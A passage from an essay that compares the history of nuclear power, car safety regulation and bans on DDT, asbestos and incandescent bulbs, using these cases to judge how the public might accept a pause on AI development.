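Slower growth in demand explains much of this. American electricity use had been growing by about 7% a year, but after the oil shock of 1973, growth fell to between 2% and 3%. A utility that planned for 7% growth would have expected to need 97% more power in ten years, but at 2.5% growth it would have needed only 28% more. Costs also rose, and reactors started between the mid-1960s and the late 1970s cost about three times their original estimates on average.

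Protesters contributed to those costs by fighting licences in court and pressing for stricter safety rules, since each year of delay added interest on the loans for a half-built plant. So the effects of protest and cost can't be completely separated. But demand for electricity would have slowed even without protests, and a utility with too much capacity had no reason to fight for another reactor.

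Accidents changed the politics more abruptly. Sweden's main parties agreed to a referendum within days of the accident at Three Mile Island. Italy voted in 1987, the year after a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine, and again in 2011, three months after a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima plant in Japan. Austria voted before all three accidents, so a referendum did not require one.

In Germany, hundreds of thousands of people marched against nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s, yet governments kept supporting it for decades, even after the Chernobyl accident, as Deutsche Welle's *Atomausstieg trotz Energiekrise* (2023) recounts. Protesters did stop individual projects. In 1975, for example, they occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl, and the reactor was never built. They also helped found the Green party, which entered the national government in 1998 and negotiated the first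 plan to phase out nuclear power.

In 2010 Angela Merkel's government extended the lives of Germany's nuclear reactors by an average of twelve years. Charlie Harrison, a researcher on protest movements, cites an estimate that the extension was worth around €73 billion in extra profit to the energy companies. Merkel reversed course within days of the Fukushima accident, although nothing had happened to any German reactor and the companies had as much to lose as before. In June 2011 the German parliament voted 513 to 79 to close every reactor by the end of 2022.

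Harrison estimates that protest raised the probability of Germany's exit by 10 to 30 percentage points. This is a judgment based on a few hours of research into each case, and Harrison has taken part in AI protests, but the range seems reasonable. Decades of marches had not closed the plants, but without the marches Merkel might have had no phase-out plan to return to.

### Reluctant acceptance

Supporters of nuclear power have tried to make its benefits more visible, mostly by stressing public ones such as a stable climate. In the 2000s, when the government was considering new reactors, British researchers studied how well this works.

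In 2005 Nick Pidgeon, Irene Lorenzoni and Wouter Poortinga surveyed about 1,500 people in Britain. Just over half said they would accept new nuclear power stations if this would help to tackle climate change, but very few preferred nuclear power to renewable energy when given the choice. Karen Bickerstaff and colleagues, who held discussion groups, called this attitude "reluctant acceptance". People still disliked nuclear power and worried about its waste, but thought it might be less bad than a hotter climate.

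In a later survey, Adam Corner and colleagues found that the people most worried about climate change were less likely than others to favour nuclear power. The relationship reversed when the questions let people express reluctant, conditional support, for example by agreeing that they did not like nuclear power but would accept it for the sake of the climate.

This support depends on people believing that no better source of power is available. If wind and solar power become cheap and reliable enough, people will no longer have that reason to accept reactors.

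A German poll from March 2026 shows a similar pattern. SINUS-Institut's *40 Jahre Tschernobyl* (2026) reports that 39% of Germans chose nuclear power when they could pick any number of energy sources for the country's future, well behind solar at 62% and wind at 60%. When the question gave a reason for using nuclear power, support was higher:

| Reason for using nuclear power | Support |
|---|---|
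| None given | 39% |
| Protecting the climate | 44% |
| Cheaper electricity | 50% |
| A secure supply | 52% |

The questions had different formats, so the gaps are approximate, but these Germans found a secure supply and lower bills more persuasive than the climate.

### The energy crisis of 2022

Russia cut gas deliveries to Europe in 2022 after invading Ukraine. Electricity prices soared because gas-fired power stations often set the price, and Germans wondered whether they would have enough energy for the winter. If people had been indifferent to reactors because they couldn't see how they benefited from them, their opinions should have changed then.

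German support for closing nuclear plants was roughly 20 to 40 points lower in 2022 and 2023 than in 2011. In June 2011, 54% of Germans supported Merkel's decision to phase out nuclear power. In August 2022, the broadcaster ARD found that only 15% wanted to close the last three reactors on schedule at the end of the year, while 41% wanted to run them for a few more months and 41% wanted to keep using nuclear power in the long term. By April 2023, according to Business Standard, about a third thought it was right to close them. The questions differed, and more than a decade had passed, so the energy crisis may not account for all of the change.

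Many Germans wanted to delay the closure of nuclear plants rather than prevent it. Kyllmann (2023), in *Two thirds of Germans against shutting down last nuclear power plants*, reports a YouGov poll in which 26% of people supported a full phase-out, 32% wanted a limited extension and 33% an unlimited one. Nearly two thirds opposed closing the plants then, but 58% were content for them to close eventually. Earlier that year, ANS Nuclear Cafe's *German public supports nuclear power* (2023) reported 71% for continued use and 29% for ending it. That survey presumably counted most people who wanted a limited extension as supporters of continued use.

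The government kept the reactors open for just three and a half extra months. Public opinion may have had so little effect partly because people did not feel very strongly. Infratest dimap's *ARD-DeutschlandTrend April 2023* (2023) found that only 17% named energy as one of the country's two most important problems, putting it behind climate change and the war. Germany had come through the winter without blackouts or gas shortages, and satisfaction with how the government was securing the energy supply had risen by 16 points since October, to 43%.

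Two weeks after the closures, the Bundestag rejected a bill against the exit by 551 votes to 64 (Bundestag, 2023). That margin overstates how much politicians agreed, because the far-right AfD introduced the bill, and other parties refuse on principle to support AfD proposals.

Americans' opinions changed more slowly and fit the energy crisis less well. Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.* suggests that cheap gas helps to explain why a majority opposed nuclear energy in 2016, the only time one has since Gallup first asked the question in 1994. The polling firm Bisconti (2026) also holds that support is highest when people are worried about energy. But in 2022, when 47% of Americans worried a great deal about the availability and cost of energy, the country was evenly divided on nuclear power. By 2025 the share who worried a great deal had fallen to 35%, yet support for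 nuclear power had risen to 61%. Opinion may lag behind prices by a year or two, or something else may have raised support, such as changing views among Republicans and independents, who account for most of the increase since 2023.

### Reversals up to 2026

Governments have changed course since the crisis, mostly by keeping reactors open if they still work and allowing new ones. Reopening closed plants has been much harder.

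Belgium passed a law in 2003 to close its seven reactors by 2025. Three weeks after the invasion of Ukraine, the government decided to keep the two newest for another ten years, and in May 2025 parliament repealed the phase-out by 102 votes to 8, with 31 abstentions. The other five reactors still closed between 2022 and 2025.

Switzerland never set a closing date for its remaining plants. Its four reactors supply about a third of its electricity and may run for as long as they are safe, according to World Nuclear News' *Swiss citizens may get to vote on construction of new reactors* (2026). Parliament voted in June 2026 to lift the ban on new reactors, as News.at's *Schweizer Parlament hebt AKW-Neubauverbot auf* (2026) reported. Opponents then collected more than 131,800 signatures, above the 50,000 needed to force a referendum. The vote will be held on 28 February 2027, according to Swissinfo's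 *Switzerland to vote on nuclear power in February 2027*.

That vote could go either way. In a survey of 1,015 Swiss voters that spring, which the electricity industry commissioned, 50% favoured lifting the ban and 44% opposed it, while 79% wanted to keep the existing plants running as long as they were safe (SRF's *Atomkraft*). Support for the existing plants was 29 points higher than support for lifting the ban, which suggests that people are still much more attached to current reactors than to possible new ones. Even if the ban is lifted, no company has to build a reactor, as the business groups campaigning to lift it also say.

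Most Germans now regret their exit from nuclear power, though regret has fallen since 2023. In the SINUS-Institut poll, 53% called the exit wrong and 40% called it right. People under 30 regretted it least, at 38%, compared with 60% of those aged 70 and over. In Austria, which never ran a nuclear power station, 76% were glad to do without nuclear power. Austrians have plenty of hydropower and suffered more from Chernobyl's fallout, but they also have no experience of cheap nuclear electricity.

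A group of former plant managers told the German government in June 2026 that restarting reactors was technically feasible and sensible, according to World Nuclear News' *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* (2026). In December, Heatmap News' *Europe’s Tilt Back Toward Nuclear Is Almost Complete* (2026) still treated Germany's course as an open question, after an election in Spain that favoured parties opposed to closing Spain's nuclear plants. Energy did not decide that election; housing costs and inflation also mattered.

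Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026) found that a record 46% of Americans wanted more emphasis on nuclear power, but 53% would oppose a plant in their own area. In September 2022, as a heatwave strained the grid, California's legislature voted to keep the state's last nuclear plant open for five more years. The undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island closed in 2019 because it was losing money. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy its power if its owner reopened it.

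Microsoft wants that electricity for its data centres and, unlike a household, knows exactly which reactor it is paying for. Wilson's theory predicts that a user with such a large and obvious stake in a plant will fight to keep it open. Ordinary customers never had such a stake. They valued electricity enormously, but this did not protect nuclear power, because they could not see how their electricity was made and could get it from other sources. They wanted the reactors back when those sources became expensive or unreliable.

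Unlike people whose electricity comes from a reactor, chatbot users choose their product by name and can tell when it changes. But if they lost one company's chatbot, they could switch to another, much as electricity users can rely on other sources when a reactor closes. A ban on all chatbots would be more like cutting off the electricity.

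## Cars: safety rules instead of limits on their spread

By 1923 motor vehicles were killing 17,000 to 18,000 Americans a year, about three quarters of them pedestrians, the historian Peter Norton explains in 99% Invisible's *The Modern Moloch*. Yet most households later bought a car and arranged their lives around it. Unlike a nuclear power station's customers, drivers knew what they would lose if campaigners got their way. Cars are therefore the closest match to what worries AI campaigners, a product that people use every day and that endangers others who never agreed to the risk.

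### The vote in Cincinnati

In American cities in 1920, people walked and sold goods in the streets, children played there, and the public did not think of streets as mainly for cars. Norton (2007) explains in *Street Rivals* that most people blamed a driver who went faster than a horse for any harm that followed. This was a problem for car owners, because speed was a major reason to buy a car. Cities set very low speed limits, which the police could hardly enforce.

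Cincinnati's speed limits, from 1917, were 8 miles per hour in the business district and 15 in residential areas, and drivers generally ignored them, according to Cincinnati Magazine's *How Automobiles Chased Cincinnati’s Pedestrians Onto the Sidewalks*. In June 1922 a committee announced that it would collect signatures for a proposal to require every car in the city to have a governor, a device that shut off the engine at 25 miles per hour. According to Norton, the petition got 42,000 signatures, equal to more than a tenth of the city's population.

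The governor was formally a safety rule, since people could still buy as many cars as they liked. But it would have capped what a car could do, similar to how PauseAI wants to cap the power of new models. In town, the cap was well above the 1917 limits. Drivers would have felt the loss mostly on country roads, because the governor would have limited their cars there too.

One businessman gave the supporters their entire budget of $1,392.66. The opponents raised $7,365.50 from 2,200 donors, including some large companies, and had the Chamber of Commerce, the Academy of Medicine and the Central Labor Council on their side. They warned that the rule would build "a wall around the city", because visitors' cars would need governors too. They also pointed out that a driver could still put the car in neutral and coast downhill at any speed.

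In November 1923, 87% of voters rejected the governors, by 92,427 votes to 14,012. The proposal won only a third as many votes as it had signatures. Some people who signed may not have voted, but many probably changed their minds after hearing about the drawbacks of governors. Poll majorities for an AI pause could be just as fragile.

Car owners' attachment to speed can't explain the whole result. America had about one car for every two households, and probably fewer in big cities, so many people without cars must have voted no. Opponents had given them a reason by predicting that the whole city would lose trade and become a national joke.

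### Changing what streets were for

The vote frightened car dealers, motor clubs and manufacturers even though they won it. Norton argues that it led them to fight for the car's place in the city by persuading people that streets were for vehicles and that pedestrians were responsible for their own safety.

They found the word "jaywalker" useful for this, because "jay" was an insult for a country bumpkin. In safety campaigns of the early 1920s, Boy Scouts gave people who crossed in the wrong place cards explaining that conditions had changed since the days of horses. At a parade in New York, a clown playing a jaywalker let a slow Model T bump into him repeatedly. Los Angeles passed an ordinance in 1925 that gave vehicles priority over pedestrians, and a national conference made it the basis of a model law for other cities in 1927–28 (ITS International's *Walk, don’t walk, actually just don’t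 walk*).

Historians disagree about how much of this the public wanted. Norton cites Scott Bottles, who concluded from Los Angeles that people preferred cars to public transport, and Clay McShane, who emphasises the shared interests of car groups and city planners. The Cincinnati vote gives some support to both views, since the opponents outspent the supporters by five to one but also won by more than six to one. Governors were still being discussed after the vote, and in a survey published in 1926, 318 police chiefs favoured them and 161 did not.

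According to Norton, most people agreed by 1930, some grudgingly, that streets were chiefly for motor traffic. Cincinnati's annual road deaths rose from 103 in 1923 to 201 in 1934. By then, safety campaigners mostly asked how to make drivers, pedestrians and roads safer, and few questioned whether cars belonged in cities.

### Nader and the 1966 act

Ralph Nader, then a young lawyer, turned attention to the vehicle itself with *Unsafe at Any Speed*, published in November 1965. The book argued that a crash involves two collisions: the car hits something, and then the people inside hit the steering column, dashboard or windscreen. Engineers knew how to make the second collision less deadly, but manufacturers preferred to spend money on styling and to blame drivers for accidents.

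General Motors hired private detectives to look into Nader's life, and in March 1966 its president apologised at a Senate hearing. The scandal brought Nader's cause a lot of publicity. That September President Johnson signed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which both houses had passed unanimously.

The act told the federal government to set minimum safety standards for new vehicles and their equipment. It also prohibited anyone from selling or importing a vehicle that did not meet them, as *FMVSS Interpretation* (Schneider, 1974), a letter from the government's road safety agency, explains. Manufacturers had to tell owners about safety defects. The first standards applied to cars built from 1968 and covered features such as seat belts and steering columns that collapse in a crash.

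The act did not limit how many cars Americans could buy, how far they could drive them or how fast the cars could go, so politicians could vote for it without asking anyone to drive less. Nobody had to give up or alter a car they already owned. Carmakers bore the cost at first and could pass it on in the price of a new car, where few buyers would notice it.

### What happened to deaths

These are rounded figures from federal statistics:

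| Year | Deaths on American roads | Deaths per 100 million miles driven |
|---|---|---|
| 1923 | 18,000 | 21 |
| 1966 | 51,000 | 5.5 |
| 1972 | 55,000 | 4.3 |
| 2014 | 33,000 | 1.1 |
| 2023 | 41,000 | 1.3 |

The fall in road deaths per mile after 1966 can't simply be credited to the act, because the rate had been falling almost as fast before it. The rate fell by about three quarters between 1923 and 1966, with no federal standards, and by about 80% between 1966 and 2014, which is 3.1% a year before the act and 3.3% a year after it. Better roads, faster ambulances, campaigns against drunk driving and more experienced drivers all helped in one period or both.

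Still, the act probably saved many lives. The easiest improvements tend to come first, so without new measures the rate might have fallen more slowly after 1966. The road safety agency estimates that vehicle safety technologies saved about 600,000 lives between 1960 and 2012, more than half of them through seat belts. The agency was judging its own work, and manufacturers would have adopted some of those technologies anyway, but even half that number would be a major achievement.

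Total deaths fell much less than the death rate because Americans drove about three and a half times as many miles in 2023 as in 1966. The 41,000 deaths in 2023 reflect both much safer cars and a policy that let driving grow. Nearly 180,000 people would have died that year at the 1966 death rate, and about 12,000 if Americans had driven only as much as they did in 1966.

### The seat-belt interlock

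Safety rules for cars were popular as long as drivers hardly noticed them. In the early 1970s most Americans did not wear the seat belts their cars now had, and a warning light and buzzer did little to change this. So the road safety agency required 1974 models to have an interlock that stopped the engine from starting until the people in the front seats had pulled out or fastened their belts.

The device raised belt use at first. The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004) reviews two studies in which about 28% of drivers wore belts in 1973 models, which had only the light and buzzer. In 1974 models, the figure was 59% in one study and 67% in the other. But use declined as drivers disconnected the device or found ways around it. In an earlier test with rental cars, a third of drivers had said they would disconnect such a system in their own car.

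Someone was soon selling a device to defeat the interlock, which prompted Schneider's letter. The road safety agency, NHTSA (1974), warned dealers not to disconnect interlocks on cars they were selling. It also supported a bill to stop repair shops from disabling safety equipment, though the bill would not have applied to owners.

After receiving many angry letters, Congress passed the *Motor Vehicle and Schoolbus Safety Amendments of 1974* that October. The act barred the government from requiring interlocks, or any seat-belt buzzer that lasted more than eight seconds. It also let Congress veto any future rule that required air bags. The short chime that replaced the interlock had almost no effect on belt use. In a test at Phoenix airport, 13.1% of drivers whose rental cars had the chime wore lap and shoulder belts, compared with 12.8% of those whose cars had no reminder.

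Congress still supported car safety. The same act required manufacturers to repair safety defects free of charge and ordered new standards for school buses. Those rules required no effort from drivers. The interlock also saved lives, but it annoyed people because the car would not start when they put a bag of shopping on the passenger seat.

A rule that interferes with daily use can still succeed later. In 1984 states began passing laws that required people to wear seat belts. Carmakers lobbied hard for these laws because the government had said it might drop its demand for air bags or automatic belts if enough states passed them. By 1992, 93% of Americans lived under such a law, and about ten years later 75% wore belts. Complying took the same few seconds as it had with the interlock, but a driver who broke the law could still start the car. *Buckling Up* also blames the interlock's failure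 on the agency's haste in introducing it without adequate trials and before most people believed belts were worth wearing.

Users may care less about whether a rule restrains AI or regulates its safety than about whether they notice the rule. An identity check every time someone opened a chatbot might well anger more people than a halt to training stronger models.

### Dutch streets

Very few governments have capped the number of cars. Singapore has done so since 1990 by making buyers bid for a limited supply of permits. More often, governments have restricted where people may drive or charged them for driving, and the Netherlands went unusually far.

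Dutch car ownership rose from 45 per 1,000 people in 1960 to about 200 in 1970 (Bruno, Dekker and Lemos, *Mobility protests in the Netherlands of the 1970s*, 2021). In 1971 traffic killed 3,300 people, 500 of them children (Streetsblog Chicago, *The Origins of Holland's "Stop Murdering Children" Street Safety Movement*, 2013). A speeding driver killed one of those children, six-year-old Simone Langenhoff, as she cycled to school (99% Invisible, *De Fiets is Niets*). Her father, the journalist Vic Langenhoff, wrote an article titled "Stop de Kindermoord" ("Stop the Child Murder"), and activists in Amsterdam took the phrase as their name.

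They occupied places where people had died, closed streets so that children could play, and took dozens of singing children to The Hague to meet members of parliament. Several restrictions on cars followed during the decade:

- The *woonerf*, a street where people on foot have priority and bends, plants and narrow sections force cars to go slowly, entered the national traffic code in 1976.
- Groningen divided its centre into quarters that cyclists could ride between but drivers could not.
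- Enschede's council voted to remove cars from its centre altogether.

All of the 20 largest Dutch cities now limit or discourage driving in their centres.

Bruno and colleagues interviewed ten people who had taken part, mostly activists and officials who had reason to remember the campaign as important. The researchers also identify conditions that made success easier. In many cities, about 30% of trips were still by bicycle, so many voters stood to gain from restrictions on cars. Cities could redesign their streets without asking parliament. Political parties did not treat children's deaths as a left-right issue.

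Timing also helped the Dutch. In 1970, the United States had more than twice as many cars per person as the Netherlands, and Americans had been rebuilding their cities around cars for decades. The Dutch acted while many people remembered streets with little traffic and could still get around without driving. Roughly half of American adults do not use chatbots, so AI campaigners may be at a similar stage, though chatbots are spreading faster than cars did in the Netherlands.

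The Dutch restricted cars in particular places but did not limit car ownership, which is now in line with the rest of Europe. As the streets became safer, fewer people felt a need to campaign, and membership of the Cyclists' Union fell from nearly 20,000 to 13,000 between 1979 and 1988. Later governments preferred to promote cycling in ways that did not inconvenience drivers.

### Paying to drive into the city

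Stockholm and New York both charged drivers for entering the centre, and in both cities the charge became more popular after it began. Stockholm ran a trial from January to July 2006. Drivers paid each time they crossed the inner-city boundary in either direction, up to about €6 a day, and traffic across the boundary fell by 22%. When the trial ended, traffic almost returned to its old level. That September, 53% of the city's voters chose to keep the charge, and it became permanent in August 2007.

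Just before the trial, only 34% had said they would probably or most likely vote yes, according to Jonas Eliasson, who designed the scheme and is quoted in TransportXtra's *Introducing road user charging need not be political suicide*. Harvard Graduate School of Design (2020) puts support before the trial at 43%, so the size of the change depends on the poll. Support kept rising after the referendum and eventually passed two thirds.

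In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul stopped a planned toll in June 2024, a few weeks before it was due to start. Trotter (2026), in *How Kathy Hochul Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Congestion Pricing*, describes how Hochul revived it at a lower price days after that year's presidential election. Since 5 January 2025 most drivers have paid $9 to enter Manhattan below 60th Street at busy times. The Siena polls come from Streetsblog Mass' *Globe/Suffolk Poll Confirms That Fewer Drivers Would Clog City’s Roadways* (2026), Siena Research Institute's *Siena College New York State Poll* (2025) and, for the city in December, Partnership for New York City (2025):

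| Siena poll | For the toll | Against |
|---|---|---|
| New York State, December 2024 (before) | 29% | 51% |
| New York State, March 2025 | 33% | 40% |
| New York State, May 2025 | 39% | 41% |
| New York State, June 2025 | 37% | 44% |
| New York City, December 2024 (before) | 32% | not given |
| New York City, March 2025 | 42% | 35% |

Some of this change comes from how Siena worded its questions. In December it asked whether people supported the toll. Starting in March, it asked whether the toll should remain or be eliminated, offered a middle option, and mentioned that Hochul wanted to keep it and President Trump wanted to end it. In a Democratic city, Trump's opposition probably made some people friendlier to the toll. Quinnipiac University (2025) found in March that city voters opposed the toll by 54% to 41% but also disapproved of Trump's attempt to end it by 49% to 45%.

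People who lived with the toll's effects also liked it more than those who mostly saw its cost. In June 2025, more city voters wanted to keep it than end it, while suburban voters wanted to end it by 58% to 29%. The toll was still running in September 2026, which Kessler (2026) celebrates in *A Congestion Pricing Victory Lap*.

### Why people came round

Support for Stockholm's congestion charge rose only partly because drivers saw emptier roads and decided the charge was worth the money. *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome* (Eliasson, 2014) found that self-interest and belief in the charge's effects predicted well who supported it at any one time, but explained only a minor part of the rise in support. Respondents seem not to have noticed about three quarters of the reduction in their own car trips. They were also unaware of more than half of the change in their opinions, so many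 former opponents apparently forgot that they had ever been against the charge.

Drivers who cut their trips without noticing can't have suffered much from it. *The development of public attitudes towards the Stockholm congestion trial* (2008) concludes that opinion shifted mainly because people learned from experience how the charge affected their own well-being, rather than because they better understood its effects on traffic. It suggests that trials may be more persuasive than information.

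People's opinions beforehand were also weak. Hess and Borjesson (2016) discuss the theory that attitudes are unstable when people have little experience of the subject. Voting no is the safe choice before a charge begins because it keeps things as they are, but a year later keeping things as they are means keeping the charge. Eliasson adds that politicians and the public came to see the charge differently over time, and no longer associated it with the same dispute.

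None of this guarantees success. Opinion in Gothenburg also improved after a congestion charge began there in 2013, but 57% voted against it in a referendum the next year. The city kept it anyway. *Long‑Term Effects of the Swedish Congestion Charges* reports that support later slipped a little in both Swedish cities when officials revised the charges. *Explaining public acceptance of congestion charging*, a study of Bergen in Norway, warns that researchers focus on the success stories and overlook differences between neighbourhoods.

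An AI pause could benefit from some of the same effects. If existing chatbots kept working, users might find after a few months that they had lost less than they feared, and the pause would come to seem normal. But a catastrophe prevented by a pause would be invisible, unlike the emptier streets in Stockholm. Users might also mind the pause more over time, particularly if they heard about better models abroad.

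### What regulation gained and gave up

American safety campaigners won a unanimous vote in Congress by seeking to regulate cars, which no proposal to limit driving could have done. They also won steadily stricter standards and free repairs for defects, and their work helped cut the death rate by four fifths. Drivers gave up almost nothing, and when a rule did bother them, they got Congress to remove it within about a year of its introduction.

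In return for safety rules, campaigners lost most of their influence over how many cars there were, how fast they could go and who had priority on the street. People outside the car bore much of the resulting harm. Federal standards concentrated on drivers and passengers, and in 2024 the road safety agency was still only proposing a rule to protect pedestrians' heads from the fronts of cars. About 7,300 pedestrians died on American roads in 2023. An AI law that protected chatbot users from bad advice or leaked data could similarly leave everyone else unprotected, because the disasters that AI campaigners fear would also harm people who don't use AI.

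Regulators also had plenty of time to respond to the dangers of cars. About a million and a half Americans had died on the roads before the 1966 act, but the deaths came a few at a time, and engineers could learn something from each crash to use in the next car. Regulating a product after it has spread works much better for that kind of danger than for one that might do most of its damage the first time it goes wrong.

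## DDT, asbestos and incandescent bulbs: bans where substitutes existed

Most Americans had no good alternative to driving, so campaigners settled for making cars safer. But governments banned some other useful products. Households had used DDT to kill flies, asbestos brakes to stop their cars and incandescent bulbs to read by, but they cared more about getting these jobs done than about the products themselves. They could give the products up fairly easily once a substitute did the same job well enough.

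### What makes a substitute good enough

What a ban costs a user is the gap between the banned product and the next best one. Suppose the banned product is worth v to its user and costs p, while the substitute is worth w and costs q. Then:

loss from the ban = (v − p) − (w − q)

If a product worth $100 a year to its user costs $20 and has no substitute, a ban costs the user $80. If a substitute worth $95 is available for $25, the ban costs the user only $10. People may therefore value a product highly and still have little reason to defend it, as with nuclear power, because electricity also came from other sources.

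Four tests help to show whether a substitute is good enough:

- Performance: does it do the job as well, including in awkward cases?
- Price: what does it cost, including any new equipment it needs?
- Timing: can people buy enough of it when the ban starts?
- Harms of its own: is it dangerous, and to whom?

The last test is easy to overlook because the harm may affect someone other than the user. A substitute may also pass the tests for one use but not for another.

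### DDT

DDT was a cheap insecticide that broke down so slowly that it kept killing insects long after spraying. For the same reason, it built up in fish and birds, and it thinned the eggshells of ospreys and other birds of prey. In 1962, Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* made many Americans worry about DDT.

In June 1972 William Ruckelshaus, head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), cancelled nearly all the remaining uses of DDT in the United States. By then Americans were using about 85% less DDT than in 1959, when use peaked at nearly 80 million pounds. EPA's *DDT Regulatory History* (1975) attributes the decline to resistant insects, better insecticides, public concern and government restrictions. The Department of Agriculture had already cancelled the use of DDT against house flies and cockroaches, and in 1969 had begun to do the same for homes and gardens. More than 80% of the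 DDT still in use went on cotton, so the ban mainly affected cotton growers.

Cotton growers' main substitute for DDT was methyl parathion, which worked against most cotton pests, including many that had become resistant to DDT. EPA's *DDT* (1975), a review requested by a congressional committee, estimated that the ban raised the cost of growing cotton by $7.75 million a year, or a few cents for each American consumer. But about 10,000 farms in the South-East each paid more than $600 extra a year when the cotton industry was already struggling. As Wilson's theory predicts, the opposition came from the few who had a lot to lose. Pesticide companies sued, and a federal appeals court upheld the ban in December 1973.

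Methyl parathion, a substitute for DDT, broke down much faster but was far more poisonous to the people who handled it. In his order banning DDT, Ruckelshaus mentioned four deaths that had occurred when farmers started using methyl parathion on tobacco. He therefore delayed the ban until the end of 1972, which gave officials six months to start training farm workers. The 1975 review found no large increase in poisonings because of the ban, but it also found the data too poor for a detailed comparison. The ban reduced a danger to wildlife, and perhaps a cancer risk to everyone, but it also exposed farm workers to a more immediate danger.

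Ruckelshaus considered the evidence crop by crop. He was unsure whether growers had an adequate substitute for DDT on onions, stored sweet potatoes and the sweet peppers of one region on the east coast, so he let them present more evidence. In 1973 and 1974 the EPA temporarily allowed DDT against a weevil that attacked peas and a moth that attacked forests, because nothing else worked well enough. In 1975 it refused to let Louisiana spray 2.25 million pounds of DDT on cotton.

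The American ban never stopped anyone from using DDT against malaria. The 1972 order expressly allowed public health officials to use it for disease control (clause reprinted in timpanogos.blog, 2014), and American companies could keep exporting it.

The Stockholm Convention, a 2001 treaty on long-lasting pollutants, made a similar exception. Governments may use DDT against insects that carry disease if they have no locally safe, effective and affordable alternative. South Africa, for example, had switched from DDT to newer insecticides in 1996, but a mosquito resistant to them returned and malaria cases rose several-fold. The government went back to DDT in 2000 and cases fell steeply, though clinics also introduced a better drug at about the same time.

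### Asbestos in court

Asbestos is a fibrous mineral that resists heat and most chemicals. Manufacturers put it in insulation, cement, pipes and brakes. People who breathe in its fibres can develop cancer decades later.

In 1989 the EPA ordered a ban on almost all asbestos products, in three stages. It set later deadlines for products where it expected good substitutes to take longer to develop. The agency estimated that the ban would cost $450 million to $800 million and save 202 lives, or 148 if it gave less weight to lives saved later.

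Asbestos companies and others challenged the rule, and in 1991 the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit threw most of it out in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (Smith, 1991). The Toxic Substances Control Act, the law behind the rule, required the EPA to choose the least burdensome way of reducing an unreasonable risk. The court found that the agency had compared a ban with no further regulation, but had not calculated how many lives it could save with warning labels or stricter workplace rules.

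The judges also objected to how the EPA handled substitutes. For products that had none, the agency argued that a ban would push companies to invent some, and that a company could apply for a waiver if this failed. The court agreed that bans can lead to innovation, but noted that the EPA planned to grant few waivers and that companies would have to prove they deserved one. It therefore wanted stronger evidence before the agency banned a product with no substitute.

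The EPA had also declined to weigh the dangers of the substitutes, even though some were known to cause cancer. The court wrote that "a death is a death", whether asbestos or its replacement causes it. The likely replacements for asbestos water pipes were PVC and iron, and the EPA conceded that making either might cause about as many cancers as making asbestos pipe. In separate proceedings, it had estimated that PVC plants could be causing as many as 20 deaths a year.

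The EPA's case for banning asbestos was strongest for brakes, because they accounted for nearly three quarters of the deaths it expected to prevent. Almost all new vehicles already had disc brakes without asbestos, and the court thought a ban in new cars looked reasonable. Replacing asbestos was harder in older cars because their brakes were designed around it. In a study the EPA had commissioned, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers warned that substitutes might not stop these cars as safely.

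For other products, the EPA's own figures made the ban look extremely expensive:

| Asbestos product | Lives saved over 13 years | Cost of the ban | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipe | 3 | $128–227 million | $43–76 million |
| Shingles | 0.32 | $23–34 million | $72–106 million |
| Coatings | 3.33 | $46–181 million | $14–54 million |
| Paper products | 0.60 | $4–5 million | $7–8 million |

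These figures exaggerate the cost per life because asbestos diseases take decades to appear and the EPA counted only lives saved by 2000. The court criticised that choice too. A young worker starting a job in 1991 would have been at risk for more than thirty years after the EPA stopped counting.

The surviving parts of the ban covered new uses of asbestos and a few products no longer being made. After this defeat, lawyers long considered the Toxic Substances Control Act to have no practical force (Rothschild, 2024). Congress removed the "least burdensome" requirement in 2016, but the EPA must still consider whether alternatives will be available when a ban takes effect.

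### Asbestos bans that lasted

European governments showed that a country could do without almost all asbestos. Iceland and Norway banned most uses in the 1980s, and Italy, Germany and France followed in the 1990s. The French ban of 1997 allowed temporary exceptions where no safer substitute worked. Canada, which exported asbestos, challenged the ban at the World Trade Organization and lost in 2001. The European Union required its members to ban asbestos by 2005, but let existing chlorine plants keep using asbestos diaphragms, the screens that separated the chemicals they made.

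Chlorine was also the main difficulty when the EPA tried again. In March 2024 it banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only type of raw asbestos that companies were known to import. Eight American chlorine plants still used it. Substitutes had long worked well enough. Chemical Processing's *EPA's Historic Ban on Asbestos* notes that manufacturers already made two thirds of the country's chlorine without asbestos. But converting a plant is slow and expensive, and cities need chlorine to disinfect their drinking water.

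The EPA first proposed to give these plants two years to convert. After pressure from the industry, it allowed much longer, according to E&E News' *Biden admin bans asbestos*. Six of the eight plants must convert within five years and the rest within twelve. A company converting three plants to the newest technology gets five years for the first, eight for the second and twelve for the third. Most sheet gaskets, which seal joints between pipes, had to be free of asbestos within two years, and most other products within six months.

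The ban survived a change of president, and companies that have already paid to comply have less to gain from overturning it in court. In 2025 the Trump administration said it would reconsider the rule, then dropped the idea three weeks later, as E&E News' *EPA upholds Biden-era asbestos ban* reported. In May 2026 Olin, a chemical company directly affected by the rule, withdrew its lawsuit. The same month, other chemical companies dropped one of their claims because they already complied with the requirement at issue, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chemical Industry Coalition Drops One Claim in Asbestos Lawsuit* (2026).

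On 19 November 2026 the Fifth Circuit dismissed all the remaining challenges. In *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA*, Engelhardt (2026) wrote that none of the challengers had properly shown that the rule harmed them. Gelman (2026), in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*, points out that this is the first asbestos ban under the act to survive an appeal, and that the same court overturned the 1989 ban. But the judges did not decide whether the EPA had justified the ban, and another panel of the court had recently overturned a similar EPA rule, so the next ban on a useful chemical may be harder to defend.

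### Light bulbs

Incandescent bulbs waste most of their energy as heat. The European Union took 100-watt bulbs and frosted bulbs off the market in September 2009 and most of the others by 2012. In the United States, a law that President George W. Bush signed in 2007 set efficiency standards that ordinary incandescent bulbs could not meet. The standards took effect between 2012 and 2014, starting with the brightest bulbs.

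These are typical figures for bulbs about as bright as an old 60-watt one. They assume that people use the bulb for three hours a day and pay 15 cents per kilowatt-hour:

| Type of bulb | Power | Electricity per year |
|---|---|---|
| Incandescent | 60 watts | $9.90 |
| Halogen (an improved incandescent) | 43 watts | $7.10 |
| Compact fluorescent | 14 watts | $2.30 |
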